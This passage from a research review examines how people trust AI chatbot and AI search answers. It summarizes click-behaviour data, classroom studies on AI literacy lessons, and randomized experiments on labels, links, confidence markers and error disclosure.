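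AI summaries may not cause all of the difference between 8% and 15%. Google shows them mostly for certain kinds of search, such as long ones and questions, and people may click less after those anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for the wording of each search and for differences between people. The gap in clicking remained, though it was smaller for longer searches. The gap in how often people ended the session was much smaller for searches that began with a question word. People who ask Google a question often seem to stop there, whether or not AI wrote the answer. The paper does not claim that the summaries caused the behavior.

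Pew's method also misses some of the checking people do. Pew matched clicks to at most three sources per summary and couldn't see exactly which summary people had been shown in March. Someone who doubted a summary and typed a new search would count as continuing to use Google. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, so accepting what appears on the results page is partly an old habit.

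*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses data on US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain many messages, so the rate per message, 1.3% in July 2025, is a fairer comparison with the rate per query. But many messages ask for an email or code, where there is nothing to click on, while Google's purpose was long to send people to other sites. The Google figure is also about twice Pew's 15%, because the two studies count visits, queries and clicks differently. The gap between ChatGPT and Google is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but they make its exact size meaningless.

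Links may even make people less likely to check. Most of CNTI's interviewees took the presence of sources as proof of accuracy, and one American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to." They usually glanced at the list of sites and assumed that the answer matched them. They tended to check properly when an answer contradicted what they already believed or concerned a subject with serious consequences, such as their legal rights. Their most common method was to ask a second chatbot, which click data would miss. This is a weak check, because two chatbots may have learned the same mistake.

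### What students type

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analyzed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates at an American university exchanged with ChatGPT over a year. Quick requests for answers were by far the most common use. The phrase "what is" appeared 643 times, a phrase typical of pasted multiple-choice homework appeared 1,391 times, and "are you sure" appeared six times. Questioning or verifying answers was the rarest of the five kinds of use the researchers identified, and it appeared in the chats of only seven students.

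The students were volunteers who already used ChatGPT actively, and the logs come from older versions, some with a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2021. Checking an answer against a textbook might leave no trace in the chat, so seven out of 36 is a minimum.

It is also hard to tell from a chat log whether a user who left without comment trusted the answer. One student asked for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT invented a novel called "Floodlight," with a plot and a publication date, and credited it to Anna Godbersen. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookstores or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues see such exits as a sign that students had adjusted their trust. That may be right, but the student may equally have gone to look for the book.

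## Does a lesson or a video change students' trust?

A lesson about AI can change what students think of chatbots, but it usually has little effect on how often they expect a chatbot to be right. In several studies, researchers asked students the same questions before and after a class. Ratings of trust or accuracy mostly moved by about half a point or less on five- or six-point scales, up in some classes and down in others. Beliefs about how chatbots affect their users changed more. Students were asked to compare chatbots with search engines and books in only one of these studies, and only three people gave usable answers.

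### Three students and a video

In a fall 2025 assignment, Lamberti and colleagues asked students in two sections of an introductory computing course at George Mason University to answer seven multiple-choice questions about generative AI, watch a video, and answer the same questions again. Three of the 68 students in those sections let the researchers use their answers.

None of the three changed their mind about factual sources. Most of them said both times that generative AI gives untrustworthy responses. As a group, they still ranked internet search above generative AI for factual information. They chose books over technology as the most reliable source, presumably by two votes to one.

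Two answers on other subjects did change, both toward accepting AI. One student decided that it is okay to use AI to make art in the style of a dead artist, and one went from "not sure" to saying that instructors may use AI for any task. Lamberti and colleagues see this as a weak sign that the video influenced opinion, because answers changed on two of the six questions they analyzed (they left out the seventh). But the three students gave 18 pairs of answers to those six questions, and the answer changed in only two. People who fill in the same questionnaire twice often change an answer or two without any video in between.

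It is also hard to know what the students were reacting to, because the researchers don't give the video's subject or length. A video about copyright, unlike one of a chatbot inventing references, would give students no reason to doubt a chatbot's facts. The video may have had little to do with factual answers, since the paper's introduction is largely about AI-generated art, as are two of the questions.

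A student using a chatbot can ask about their home town and notice a wrong answer, or a string of right ones, while a student watching a video sees only the examples that someone else picked. A student who already calls generative AI untrustworthy can't report trusting it even less on a question with two options.

Lamberti and colleagues "do not recommend putting a strong weight on these insights." They had expected nine or ten participants but got three. They guess that this was because they asked for permission after the final exam, whereas in an earlier study they had asked before it.

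*Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms* (Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study from the summer of 2025, does describe its video and had a control group, but it measured students' work, not their trust. Of the 74 students in six sections of two courses, 21 took part. The video ran for 12 to 15 minutes, depending on the course. It introduced large language models, explained hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), and went through two sample cases, pointing out the problems in what the AI had produced. The control group did the same written assignment without the video.

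The researchers analyzed only one of the two courses, with six students who had the video and four who did not. The students with the video did better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded those who scored zero because they never handed anything in. The two groups also took the course in different summer sessions. Even a solid result would not have shown whether the video changed students' trust, since a student can learn to find the mistake in one answer and still expect the next to be right.

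### Which beliefs moved at Virginia Tech

In a much fuller study, *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in a required course for physics majors at Virginia Tech before and after two 75-minute classes. Nearly all the students were in their first year. Of the 65 in the course, 53 answered the first survey and 42 the second. The surveys were anonymous and the staff left the room, so students had little reason to give the answers their teachers wanted.

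The lesson began with a task that chatbots did well. Students had to solve a Doppler effect problem in which the listener moved and the source of sound stood still. The Doppler effect is the change in pitch when a source and a listener move toward or away from each other. Nobody had taught the students how to solve the problem, so they asked a chatbot of their choice to explain it. Nearly everyone got the right answer, and most then rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10.

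The students then had to solve another problem using only their notes. This one had a moving source, which requires a slightly different formula from a moving listener. Suppose a siren sounds at 500 hertz, sound travels at 340 meters per second, and the siren and listener approach each other at 34 meters per second. If the listener is moving, the pitch is 500 × (340 + 34)/340, or 550 hertz. If the siren is moving, it is 500 × 340/(340 − 34), or about 556 hertz. A student who has learned one formula without knowing why it works will get the other case wrong. Most of the class got the problem wrong, and many of them looked confident.

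After a discussion, the instructors explained how large language models work and presented research on how these models affect learning. The table shows how many students agreed with some of the 18 survey statements.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| Chatbots can accurately check my work for mistakes | 54% | 48% |
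| Having a chatbot while doing homework is a net benefit to my learning | 44% | 50% |
| Help from an instructor can leave me with false confidence | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbots are better at solving problems than the average physics student | 54% | 32% |
| Help from a chatbot can leave me with false confidence | 58% | 88% |
| Using a chatbot for solutions makes me less likely to understand the concepts | 63% | 85% |
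| If I used a chatbot, deadline pressure would be a likely cause | 65% | 88% |

By the researchers' test, the changes in the first four rows could be due to chance, but those in the last four are too large to be explained that way. Some of the change could still come from differences in who answered, because fewer students took the second survey and the researchers could not match each student's answers across the two surveys.

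The statement about introductory problems is the closest to a question about trustworthiness, and agreement stayed at about 80%. That seems sensible, since the chatbots had just solved such a problem correctly for nearly everyone and the instructors had said that chatbots are accurate at this level. The class learned that people can read a correct explanation and wrongly feel sure they understood it. Belief that help can create false confidence rose by 30 points for chatbots and hardly at all for instructors, so students did not simply become more pessimistic about getting help.

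The fall from 54% to 32% is harder to explain, because the instructors had not played down what chatbots can do and the students had just watched many of their classmates fail. O'Brien and colleagues think that the explanation of how the models work may have put some students off. One wrote "I don't trust AI as much at all anymore" because chatbots were "probability machines." The fall is consistent with the 82%, since someone can believe that both a chatbot and the average physics major solve introductory problems accurately.

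The lesson also made students less comfortable with their own habits. Before it, 53% said they used chatbots to get solutions more often than they thought best for learning, and afterwards 75% did. The second survey came too soon to show whether students then used chatbots less. Their stated reasons for using them, deadlines and convenience, were as strong as before or stronger.

### Does knowing how a chatbot works lower trust?

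After learning that a chatbot predicts one word after another, the student who wrote about probability machines trusted it less, as many people would expect. In other classes, students' trust rose.

*A learning module for generative AI literacy in a biomedical engineering classroom* (Wang, Chan and Tamura, 2025) reports a test of a 60-minute lecture given in the last week of a machine learning course at the University of California, Davis. The lecture covered how a chatbot cuts text into pieces, turns the pieces into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and uses a large network to produce new text from them. Thirteen students rated statements from 1 to 6 in surveys at the beginning and end of the class.

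Students' agreement that chatbots generate highly accurate answers rose from 2.6 to 3.2. With 13 students, the rise could be due to chance, and both figures are on the "disagree" side of the scale. Students also became more confident that they could use chatbots' output effectively (4.2 to 4.6) and more optimistic about future models (4.2 to 5.0). Their rating of chatbots' freedom from bias stayed very low, at about 1.9, probably because an earlier part of the course had covered bias.

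The students who rated the instructor's attitude toward chatbots thought it was favorable, and thought so more strongly after the lecture, when their average rating was 4.9 out of 6. They were very surprised to hear afterwards that the instructor didn't use chatbots at all. Students may therefore take an hour-long lecture on a technology as a recommendation of it, whatever the teacher's view, and this may explain some of the rise in optimism.

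The 71 computer science students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* had an 80-minute class on GitHub Copilot at the University of California San Diego. The instructor spent ten minutes on how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features, and pointed out several of its mistakes. The students then tried Copilot on a small task. They rated six statements from 1 to 5 before and after the class.

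Students' agreement that they understood Copilot well enough to predict what it would do rose the most, from 2.59 to 3.58. Agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" barely changed, going from 3.18 to 3.06. Agreement with the statement about believing the output without knowing for certain that it is correct, which is almost exactly what trust means in this report, went from 2.42 to 2.49.

These ratings stayed flat, but when asked directly, 49% of the same students said their trust had gone up. The two results probably differ because of how the questions work. Someone who has just learned to use a tool feels better about it and says so when asked about a change, but may still tick the same number on a scale. Students may also have taken "trust" to mean confidence in using the tool, which did rise.

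Learning how generative AI works can raise or lower a student's trust. It can be alarming to learn that the answers come from probabilities, but it can also be reassuring to find the tool less mysterious. The effect may depend on what the student expected. The Davis students had already taken nearly a whole course in machine learning, so probabilities would not have shocked them.

### Looking for mistakes in a subject one knows

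Ratings fell most clearly in a class where students criticized a chatbot's work in their own field. *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024) covers 39 trainee physics teachers in Dresden in spring 2023. The trainees had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, plan lessons on energy and power for pupils aged about 13. They then judged the plans for clarity, correctness, appropriateness to the pupils' level, and precision, using a written definition of each.

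The trainees' average rating of the quality of ChatGPT's answers fell from 3.16 to 2.66 out of 5. Their rating of its helpfulness fell less, from 3.31 to 3.08, and that drop could be due to chance. They complained that ChatGPT explained technical terms with other technical terms, ignored the age of the class, and listed pupil misconceptions that no pupil would hold for long. One trainee had rated the quality at 4 after getting a good grade for a paper written with ChatGPT, but later lowered the rating to 2 and concluded, "The more complex the question, the worse the answer."

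That trainee's opinion became lower and more precise. Others found the same faults but kept their ratings high because they were impressed that ChatGPT could produce a lesson plan at all. Sadidi and Prestel call this confirmation bias and saw it mostly in people who had used ChatGPT before. But a trainee can think a plan is superficial and still useful without being biased.

The checklist helped only with faults that the trainees knew how to look for. In a task before they had the checklist, 38 of the 39 didn't notice that ChatGPT had left out the required real-world context, although their training had covered it. This limits how much such an exercise can change trust in factual answers, since people mostly look up facts they don't already know.

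Teaching pupils to think critically about ChatGPT doesn't guarantee that they will become more critical of it. In *ChatGPT in physics education*, Bitzenbauer (2023) tried out two classroom activities with 53 people to develop their critical thinking. Afterwards, they agreed more with statements about ChatGPT's benefits and about making it part of their daily lives. The journal received the paper in early March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, so some participants may have been using it for the first time. For them, the fluency of its answers could easily have outweighed a warning about its mistakes.

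### Students can check more without saying they trust less

All the results so far are self-reported. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, also observed what pupils did. They ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school. It explained how language models produce text and why they go wrong, and the pupils practiced judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 from classes without it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Which classes got the workshop depended on the timetable.

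For each problem, the worksheet suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Three of the six suggestions left out information the chatbot needed, and the pupils didn't know this. The workshop group accepted these poor suggestions 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the control group. After accepting one, its pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. The workshop group was also better at telling when the chatbot's answer was wrong, and its final work scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

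The workshop group filled in a questionnaire about AI before and after the workshop. None of its six parts, which included trust, changed reliably, though scores for attitude toward AI and for fairness and ethics rose slightly. Pupils' scores on the questionnaire also had no relation to how well they did on the problems.

The pupils seem to have learned a way of working, though a teacher who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that the workshop failed. People can double-check a source without trusting it less. However, the pupils' checking was limited to asking the chatbot better questions. This improves the answers but isn't the same as looking facts up elsewhere, which the workshop did not cover.

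Lessons that only issue warnings can do harm. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a text about ChatGPT, but about half, chosen at random, got a longer one that explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. They spent a little over four minutes on it. All the students then solved eight math puzzles. For each puzzle they saw ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of the eight, and decided whether to use it.

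| | Read the longer text | Read the short text |
|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's answer when it was right | 37% | 19% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the one in the second row probably isn't. Overall, students given the longer text made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the others. The warning made readers more suspicious of good answers without helping them spot bad ones. A survey afterwards might well have found that trust had fallen and led people to call the lesson a success.

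### Comparing the lessons by what they contained

The next table lists the lessons where students rated or voted on the chatbot's answers both before and after.

| Lesson | What students did | What they judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden (Sadidi and Prestel) | Searched answers in their own field for faults, using a checklist | Quality of answers, 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 2.66 |
| San Diego (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*) | Learned how the tool works, saw it succeed and fail, tried it | Trust in its output, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.06 |
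| Virginia Tech (O'Brien and colleagues) | Got correct help from a chatbot, then mostly failed without it | Accuracy on introductory problems | 79% agree | 82% agree |
| Davis (Wang, Chan and Tamura) | Learned how chatbots work | Accuracy of answers, 1 to 6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| George Mason (Lamberti and colleagues) | Watched a video, subject unknown | Whether answers are trustworthy | Most of three said no | No change |

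The rows suggest that students' opinion of a chatbot's answers depends on the answers they see in class. It fell where they found many faults themselves, stayed level where the chatbot was right or gave mixed results, and if anything rose where they learned how the chatbot works without checking its output. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a few small classes that differ in age, subject and year. The Dresden trainees were judging a model that is now more than three years out of date. A teacher who repeated the exercise with a current chatbot would probably find fewer mistakes to show, so the same lesson might leave students more trusting than before.

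None of the lessons in the table had a comparison group that answered the same questions twice without taking the class, so something else may have caused the changes in trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a randomized experiment with 274 people, trust fell by about 0.4 points both in the group that took an AI tutorial and in the control group, possibly because both sessions discussed AI's limits.

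*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) used the most direct question about trust, though in a workshop outside the classroom. Twelve young adults rated how much they "trust the information or advice from AI chatbots" before and after the workshop. Their average rating fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5. Five of them lowering their rating by one point each would be enough to produce that drop.

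Another difficulty with teaching children is that they may mean something different by "trust." In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does what its maker built it to do. Older students connected trust with openness about how sure the chatbot is. If a lesson moves a 12-year-old from the first meaning to the second, the child's trust rating may change or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with how accurate the child thinks chatbots are.

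### What happened ten days later

Most of these researchers repeated their questions in the same class or within days of the lesson. In the San Diego study, however, students spent ten days after the lecture using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines, and then rated the same six statements a third time.

Again the averages changed little. Trust in the output changed to 3.31, and willingness to believe it without being certain it is correct changed to 2.55. Agreement changed reliably during the project for only one statement, that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's, which rose from 2.86 to 3.14.

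Individual students' trust changed much more than the averages did. When students were asked directly about the project, 39% said it had raised their trust and 37% said it had lowered it. Of the 35 students whose trust had gone up during the lecture, 14 said it went down during the project. Students whose trust fell mostly said that Copilot had produced wrong code or that they had needed to do part of the job themselves. One couldn't get Copilot to find the right file, even after giving it the whole program to search, and had to find the file by hand.

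Among students whose trust rose, the most common reason was that Copilot's code had been correct. Both groups used the same tool on the same assignment, so the lecture alone had not determined how much they trusted it. Their own successes and failures over ten days had more influence, though few students were ready to accept Copilot's output without checking it.

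## What happens to trust when people use or read AI answers in an experiment?

Telling people that AI wrote an answer barely changes how much they trust it, as long as the words stay the same. Telling them that a chatbot's answer was wrong sharply lowers their trust in that chatbot. Each result comes from an experiment with about 5,000 Americans. In both, researchers asked about trust within minutes, so it isn't known how long the effects last.

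Unlike a one-time survey, a randomized experiment can show what causes trust, because chance decides who sees or uses what. In large groups, differences between people, such as enthusiasm for AI, then nearly cancel out. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a large experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 15.0% of the group that read answers labeled as AI had never used generative AI, compared with 15.9% of the group that read the same answers labeled as ordinary search results. If two such groups then differ in trust by more than chance would produce, the label must be the cause.

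An experiment can show only the effects of what the researchers varied. If one group uses ChatGPT and another uses Google, the groups get different information in different layouts, and either difference could explain a gap in trust. Li and Aral therefore kept the text the same and changed only the box it appeared in and what people believed about its origin.

### The same answer, labeled as AI or as search

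In January 2024, Li and Aral typed nine questions into Google and saved the AI summaries. Four questions were plain queries, such as how often adults need vaccines, and five were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. In March and April 2024, they recruited 4,927 US adults through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned them to six groups.

One group of 814 people read the nine answers without any links, and the researchers told them that generative AI had written the text. Another 842 people read the same text in the box Google uses for web page extracts, and the researchers falsely told them that AI had not written it. They explained this to everyone at the end. Four more groups read the AI-labeled answers with one feature added. Everyone rated each answer on the five-part scale from 1 to 7 described earlier and said how willing they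 would be to share it with a friend.

The table shows how each group's average differed from that of the people who read the plain AI-labeled answers. For the last column, Li and Aral randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often the trust difference was at least as large as in the real data.

| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share | How often shuffling gave as large a trust difference |
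|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, labeled as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 | 27% |
| AI answer with links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 | 3% |
| AI answer with colors marking uncertain claims | −0.16 | −0.18 | under 1% |
| AI answer with the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 | 64% |
| AI answer after an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 | 77% |

The search label raised trust by 0.04 points, the same as if one reader in 23 had raised their rating by one point. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance in Li and Aral's main calculation, but not in the shuffling test. The likely reason is that the main calculation treated all 44,343 ratings as separate evidence, although each person gave nine. The difference in sharing held up in the shuffling test, so the paper's headline finding, that people trust generative search less than traditional search,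 has better support for sharing than for trust.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect of the label. Calculating back from the 27%, the true difference in trust is probably between about −0.03 and +0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

This seems to conflict with YouGov's finding that Americans are far more likely to trust a search engine than an AI assistant. But people answering YouGov can judge a source only by its name and what they remember or have heard about it, while people reading a paragraph about vaccines can judge the paragraph. The search group also saw one finished answer in a box instead of searching, so they couldn't choose among several websites, which students gave as a reason for trusting Google. Li and Aral tested how the word "AI" affects trust in an answer, and the effect seems to be very small.

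The sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, but 57% had at least a four-year degree, well above the national share. Graduates trusted the AI-labeled answers more than other people did, so the gap might be wider in the whole population. Democrats also outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. Republicans trusted the AI answers more, which would make the gap narrower in the whole population.

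The AI label lowered trust by more than chance would explain on only one of the nine questions, which asked about government policy to fight inflation. That answer mistakenly included measures for fighting falling prices, so people may have read more critically when they thought AI was responsible. But one result among nine is weak evidence, and trust in the vaccine answer did not reliably drop even though it also contained a mistake.

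### Links, bad links and marks of uncertainty

Adding links to an AI answer raised trust by 0.09 points, about twice the effect of the search label. For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version of the answer in which one link was broken, invented or irrelevant, and they showed each person some of these versions. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower than in answers whose links were all good, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

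Most people probably never opened the bad link. People whose answers had links made about one more click for every three answers than people without links, and spent six more seconds on each answer. That is long enough to glance at the names of the websites but not to read a page. So people seem to have taken the links as a sign that somebody could check the answer, much as CNTI's interviewees described.

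Brown (2026) observed the same pattern in a master's thesis, *Exploring Generative Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Information Retrieval Behaviors Among Students*. Ten undergraduates at a private university in the western United States looked up information with ChatGPT in one session and Google in another, in varied order so that practice wouldn't favor either tool. Their confidence in ChatGPT fell when it gave no sources and recovered when it did. They had several ways to settle a doubt on Google, but on ChatGPT their main option was to type another request. The sample is too small to show how large the effect is, and the Li and Aral result suggests that bad sources might restore confidence just as well as good ones.

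The colors in the uncertainty group worked like a feature that Google had offered in its own chatbot. Green meant that Google had found web content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colors.

Li and Aral conclude that the colors reduced trust in both versions, but their averages suggest that nearly all of the loss came from answers marked only in orange. The average loss across the whole group was 0.16 points. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, then answers with both colors must have scored between 0.04 points below and 0.01 points above the unmarked answers, so seeing both colors seems to have had little effect on trust.

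Lower trust was reasonable here, because other web pages contradicted the claims marked in orange.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found that markers can also mislead. The June 2025 experiment included 5,151 US adults from YouGov's panel who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person studied a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answer versions were wrong, sometimes dangerously so. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

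Most people also saw a mark of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%," which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average with a high-confidence mark and 3.62 with a low one. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence mark therefore affected people's ratings as much as the answer's correctness did.

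In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a general warning did not reliably change how trustworthy people found a chatbot or how credible they found its information. The study had 508 German adults read a factually correct chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such a notice, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

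Opinions attributed to other users had a clearer effect. For one group, Li and Aral added a note to each answer giving the share of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. They made up the figures at random, and each reader saw some between 65% and 95% and others between 5% and 35%. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the unfavorable figures, about five times the difference between the AI and search labels. Favorable figures raised trust and unfavorable ones lowered it, so this group's average in the table hardly changed.

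### What learning about a mistake does

After people had rated the answer, Warren and colleagues told them whether it was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. Among those who had seen a confidence mark, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. By then, the type of mark no longer made a reliable difference to their trust.

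Warren and colleagues compare this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose faith in a machine quickly after seeing it fail. But the imbalance is also what a sensible person would show. Suppose someone expects a chatbot to be right three times out of four. A right answer is what they expected, so it should raise their opinion only a little, while a wrong one is a surprise and should lower it more. If their expectations are consistent, the possible rise and fall must balance out in advance:

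0.75 × rise = 0.25 × fall, so the fall is three times the rise.

The fall in trust in the experiment was 3.1 times the rise, as we would expect if people thought the chatbot would be right about 76% of the time. The match is only suggestive because a rating scale isn't a probability, but it means the result doesn't prove that people judge chatbots unfairly.

Trust also falls more after a mistake if the answer was marked as highly confident. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence mark and by 0.41 after a low one. In interviews that Warren and colleagues held beforehand, a 17-year-old imagined finding a mistake in an answer marked as highly confident and said, "I would probably not use AI again."

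People's behavior suggests they are more forgiving than that. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans who used a chatbot at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 81% had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. They still rated chatbots' answers at 3.14 out of 5 for trustworthiness and kept using them. But the sample left out anyone who had given up on chatbots after a mistake, the reaction the 17-year-old predicted.

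The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary mistake. The chatbot had no name and people judged it on a single answer, whereas someone who has used ChatGPT for two years can weigh one error against hundreds of other answers. The researchers also told people that the answer was incorrect and asked them to rate the chatbot "knowing that", which strongly invites a lower rating. In everyday life, people usually aren't told that an answer is wrong, and the ratings before the verdict show how easily they miss mistakes. The physics answer, for example, multiplied two numbers that it should have divided, but its working looked tidy.

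Trust also depends on who corrects the mistake. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting errors made by social chatbots, which are designed for companionship and conversation. The chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Participants saw the admission as a sign of honesty and the error as an innocent slip, although some participants' trust didn't fully recover. This is good for companies that want to keep users, but less clearly good for the users, because admitting a mistake doesn't make a chatbot's next answer more likely to be right.

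### Using a chatbot or a search engine

All of these experiments gave people finished text to read. In other studies, people looked things up themselves, which is closer to ordinary use but makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this type in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, where the better car had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, and the other used an ordinary search engine. The last pair included a Toyota for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

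The people with the AI tool finished faster and were more satisfied. They chose about as accurately as the search group when the tool was right, but they tended to accept its figures when it was wrong. This measures reliance, and it shows that people will act on a false figure when nothing about it looks wrong. In a second experiment, colors that marked doubtful figures helped people spot the errors and make better choices. Measuring errors spotted and choices made is a better test of such marks than a trust rating, because it shows whether people doubted the right figures.

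Later trials measured what people came to believe. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of randomized trials with 2,858 people. Most of the team was from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants researched two political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated their belief in true and false statements before and afterwards. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, and the changes were almost exactly the same size with either tool.

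This is useful but indirect evidence about trust. If people doubted chatbot answers much more than search results, those who used a chatbot should have changed their minds less, but they didn't. The chatbots may have made up for some doubt by explaining more clearly, so equal learning doesn't prove equal trust.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in two nationally representative US samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group without help and was confident in what it had learned, but it differed little from the Google group in either respect.

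In seven experiments with 10,462 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who learned about a topic from AI answers developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They argue that people learn more when they have to find and combine the sources themselves. This does not contradict Luettgau's result, since someone can learn which of two statements is true without being able to give good advice on the subject.

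Their most relevant finding concerns other people's trust. Some participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 readers rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. InfoDocket's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the readers found advice written after AI use less trustworthy and were less willing to follow it. Li and Aral changed the label on identical text, whereas these readers saw different texts with no label. The effect therefore came from what people wrote, and it doesn't show whether the writers trusted the tool.

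A small school study, *Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education* (Masilamony, 2024), compared Google with Microsoft's Bing AI but can't settle which tool students thought more accurate. In it, 171 physics students in Texas studied for 20 minutes with Google, with Bing AI, or with no digital help. Afterwards they were asked to rate the factual accuracy of the results from the tool they had used. Only 60 filled in the questionnaire, and according to Masilamony's table just four of them were from the Google group. He doesn't report the accuracy ratings separately, but says that answers to most questions were nearly identical across groups. Students were also assigned tools by class period, not at random.

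*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experimental literature as showing gains in convenience or quality, along with risks of over-reliance and shallow learning. The summary does not include trust in the source, because most of these experiments measured how well people performed.

### Trust in an answer and trust in chatbots

People's trust in a source can differ from their belief in a particular answer it gives. Greussing and colleagues measured both in a second experiment, in February 2024, with 1,059 German adults. Everyone read the same information about sunscreen, but for half it came from ChatAI and for the other half from a scientist with a professor's title. People rated the trustworthiness of the source and the credibility of the information separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

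The scientist scored 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. For credibility, the scores were 5.38 and 4.96. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the gap in trustworthiness was about one and a half times the gap in credibility, as we would expect if readers can partly check the text themselves but have to judge the source by reputation. Both gaps are many times larger than the 0.04 points between AI and search in Li and Aral's experiment. A professor has known qualifications, but a box on a Google page has no named author, so removing its AI label gives readers much less basis for trust.

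People rated the scientist as more objective than the chatbot, and this explained most of the gap in trust. Greussing and colleagues had expected people to trust the chatbot more, on the theory that people see machines as more objective than humans. The chatbot's trust score of 5.11 was still well above the middle of the scale.

The next table sorts the experiments by what people judged.

| Experiment | What differed between groups or sessions | What people rated or did | What it measures |
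|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Label or added feature | Rated each answer | Trust in one answer |
| Warren and colleagues | Whether the answer was right, and the marks on it | Rated the answer's accuracy and the chatbot's responses | Trust in one answer and one unnamed chatbot |
| Greussing and colleagues, second experiment | Chatbot or scientist | Rated the source and the information | Trust in one source and one text |
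| Spatharioti and colleagues | AI tool or search engine | Chose between cars | Reliance |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot or internet search | Rated true and false statements | Acceptance of what they read |
| Taylor and Richey | ChatGPT, Google or no help | Answered questions and rated their confidence | Learning and confidence |
| Melumad and Yun | AI answers or web search | Wrote advice, which others rated | Trust in the writers' advice |
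| Brown | ChatGPT and Google, used by the same students | Rated and discussed both tools | Trust in each tool |

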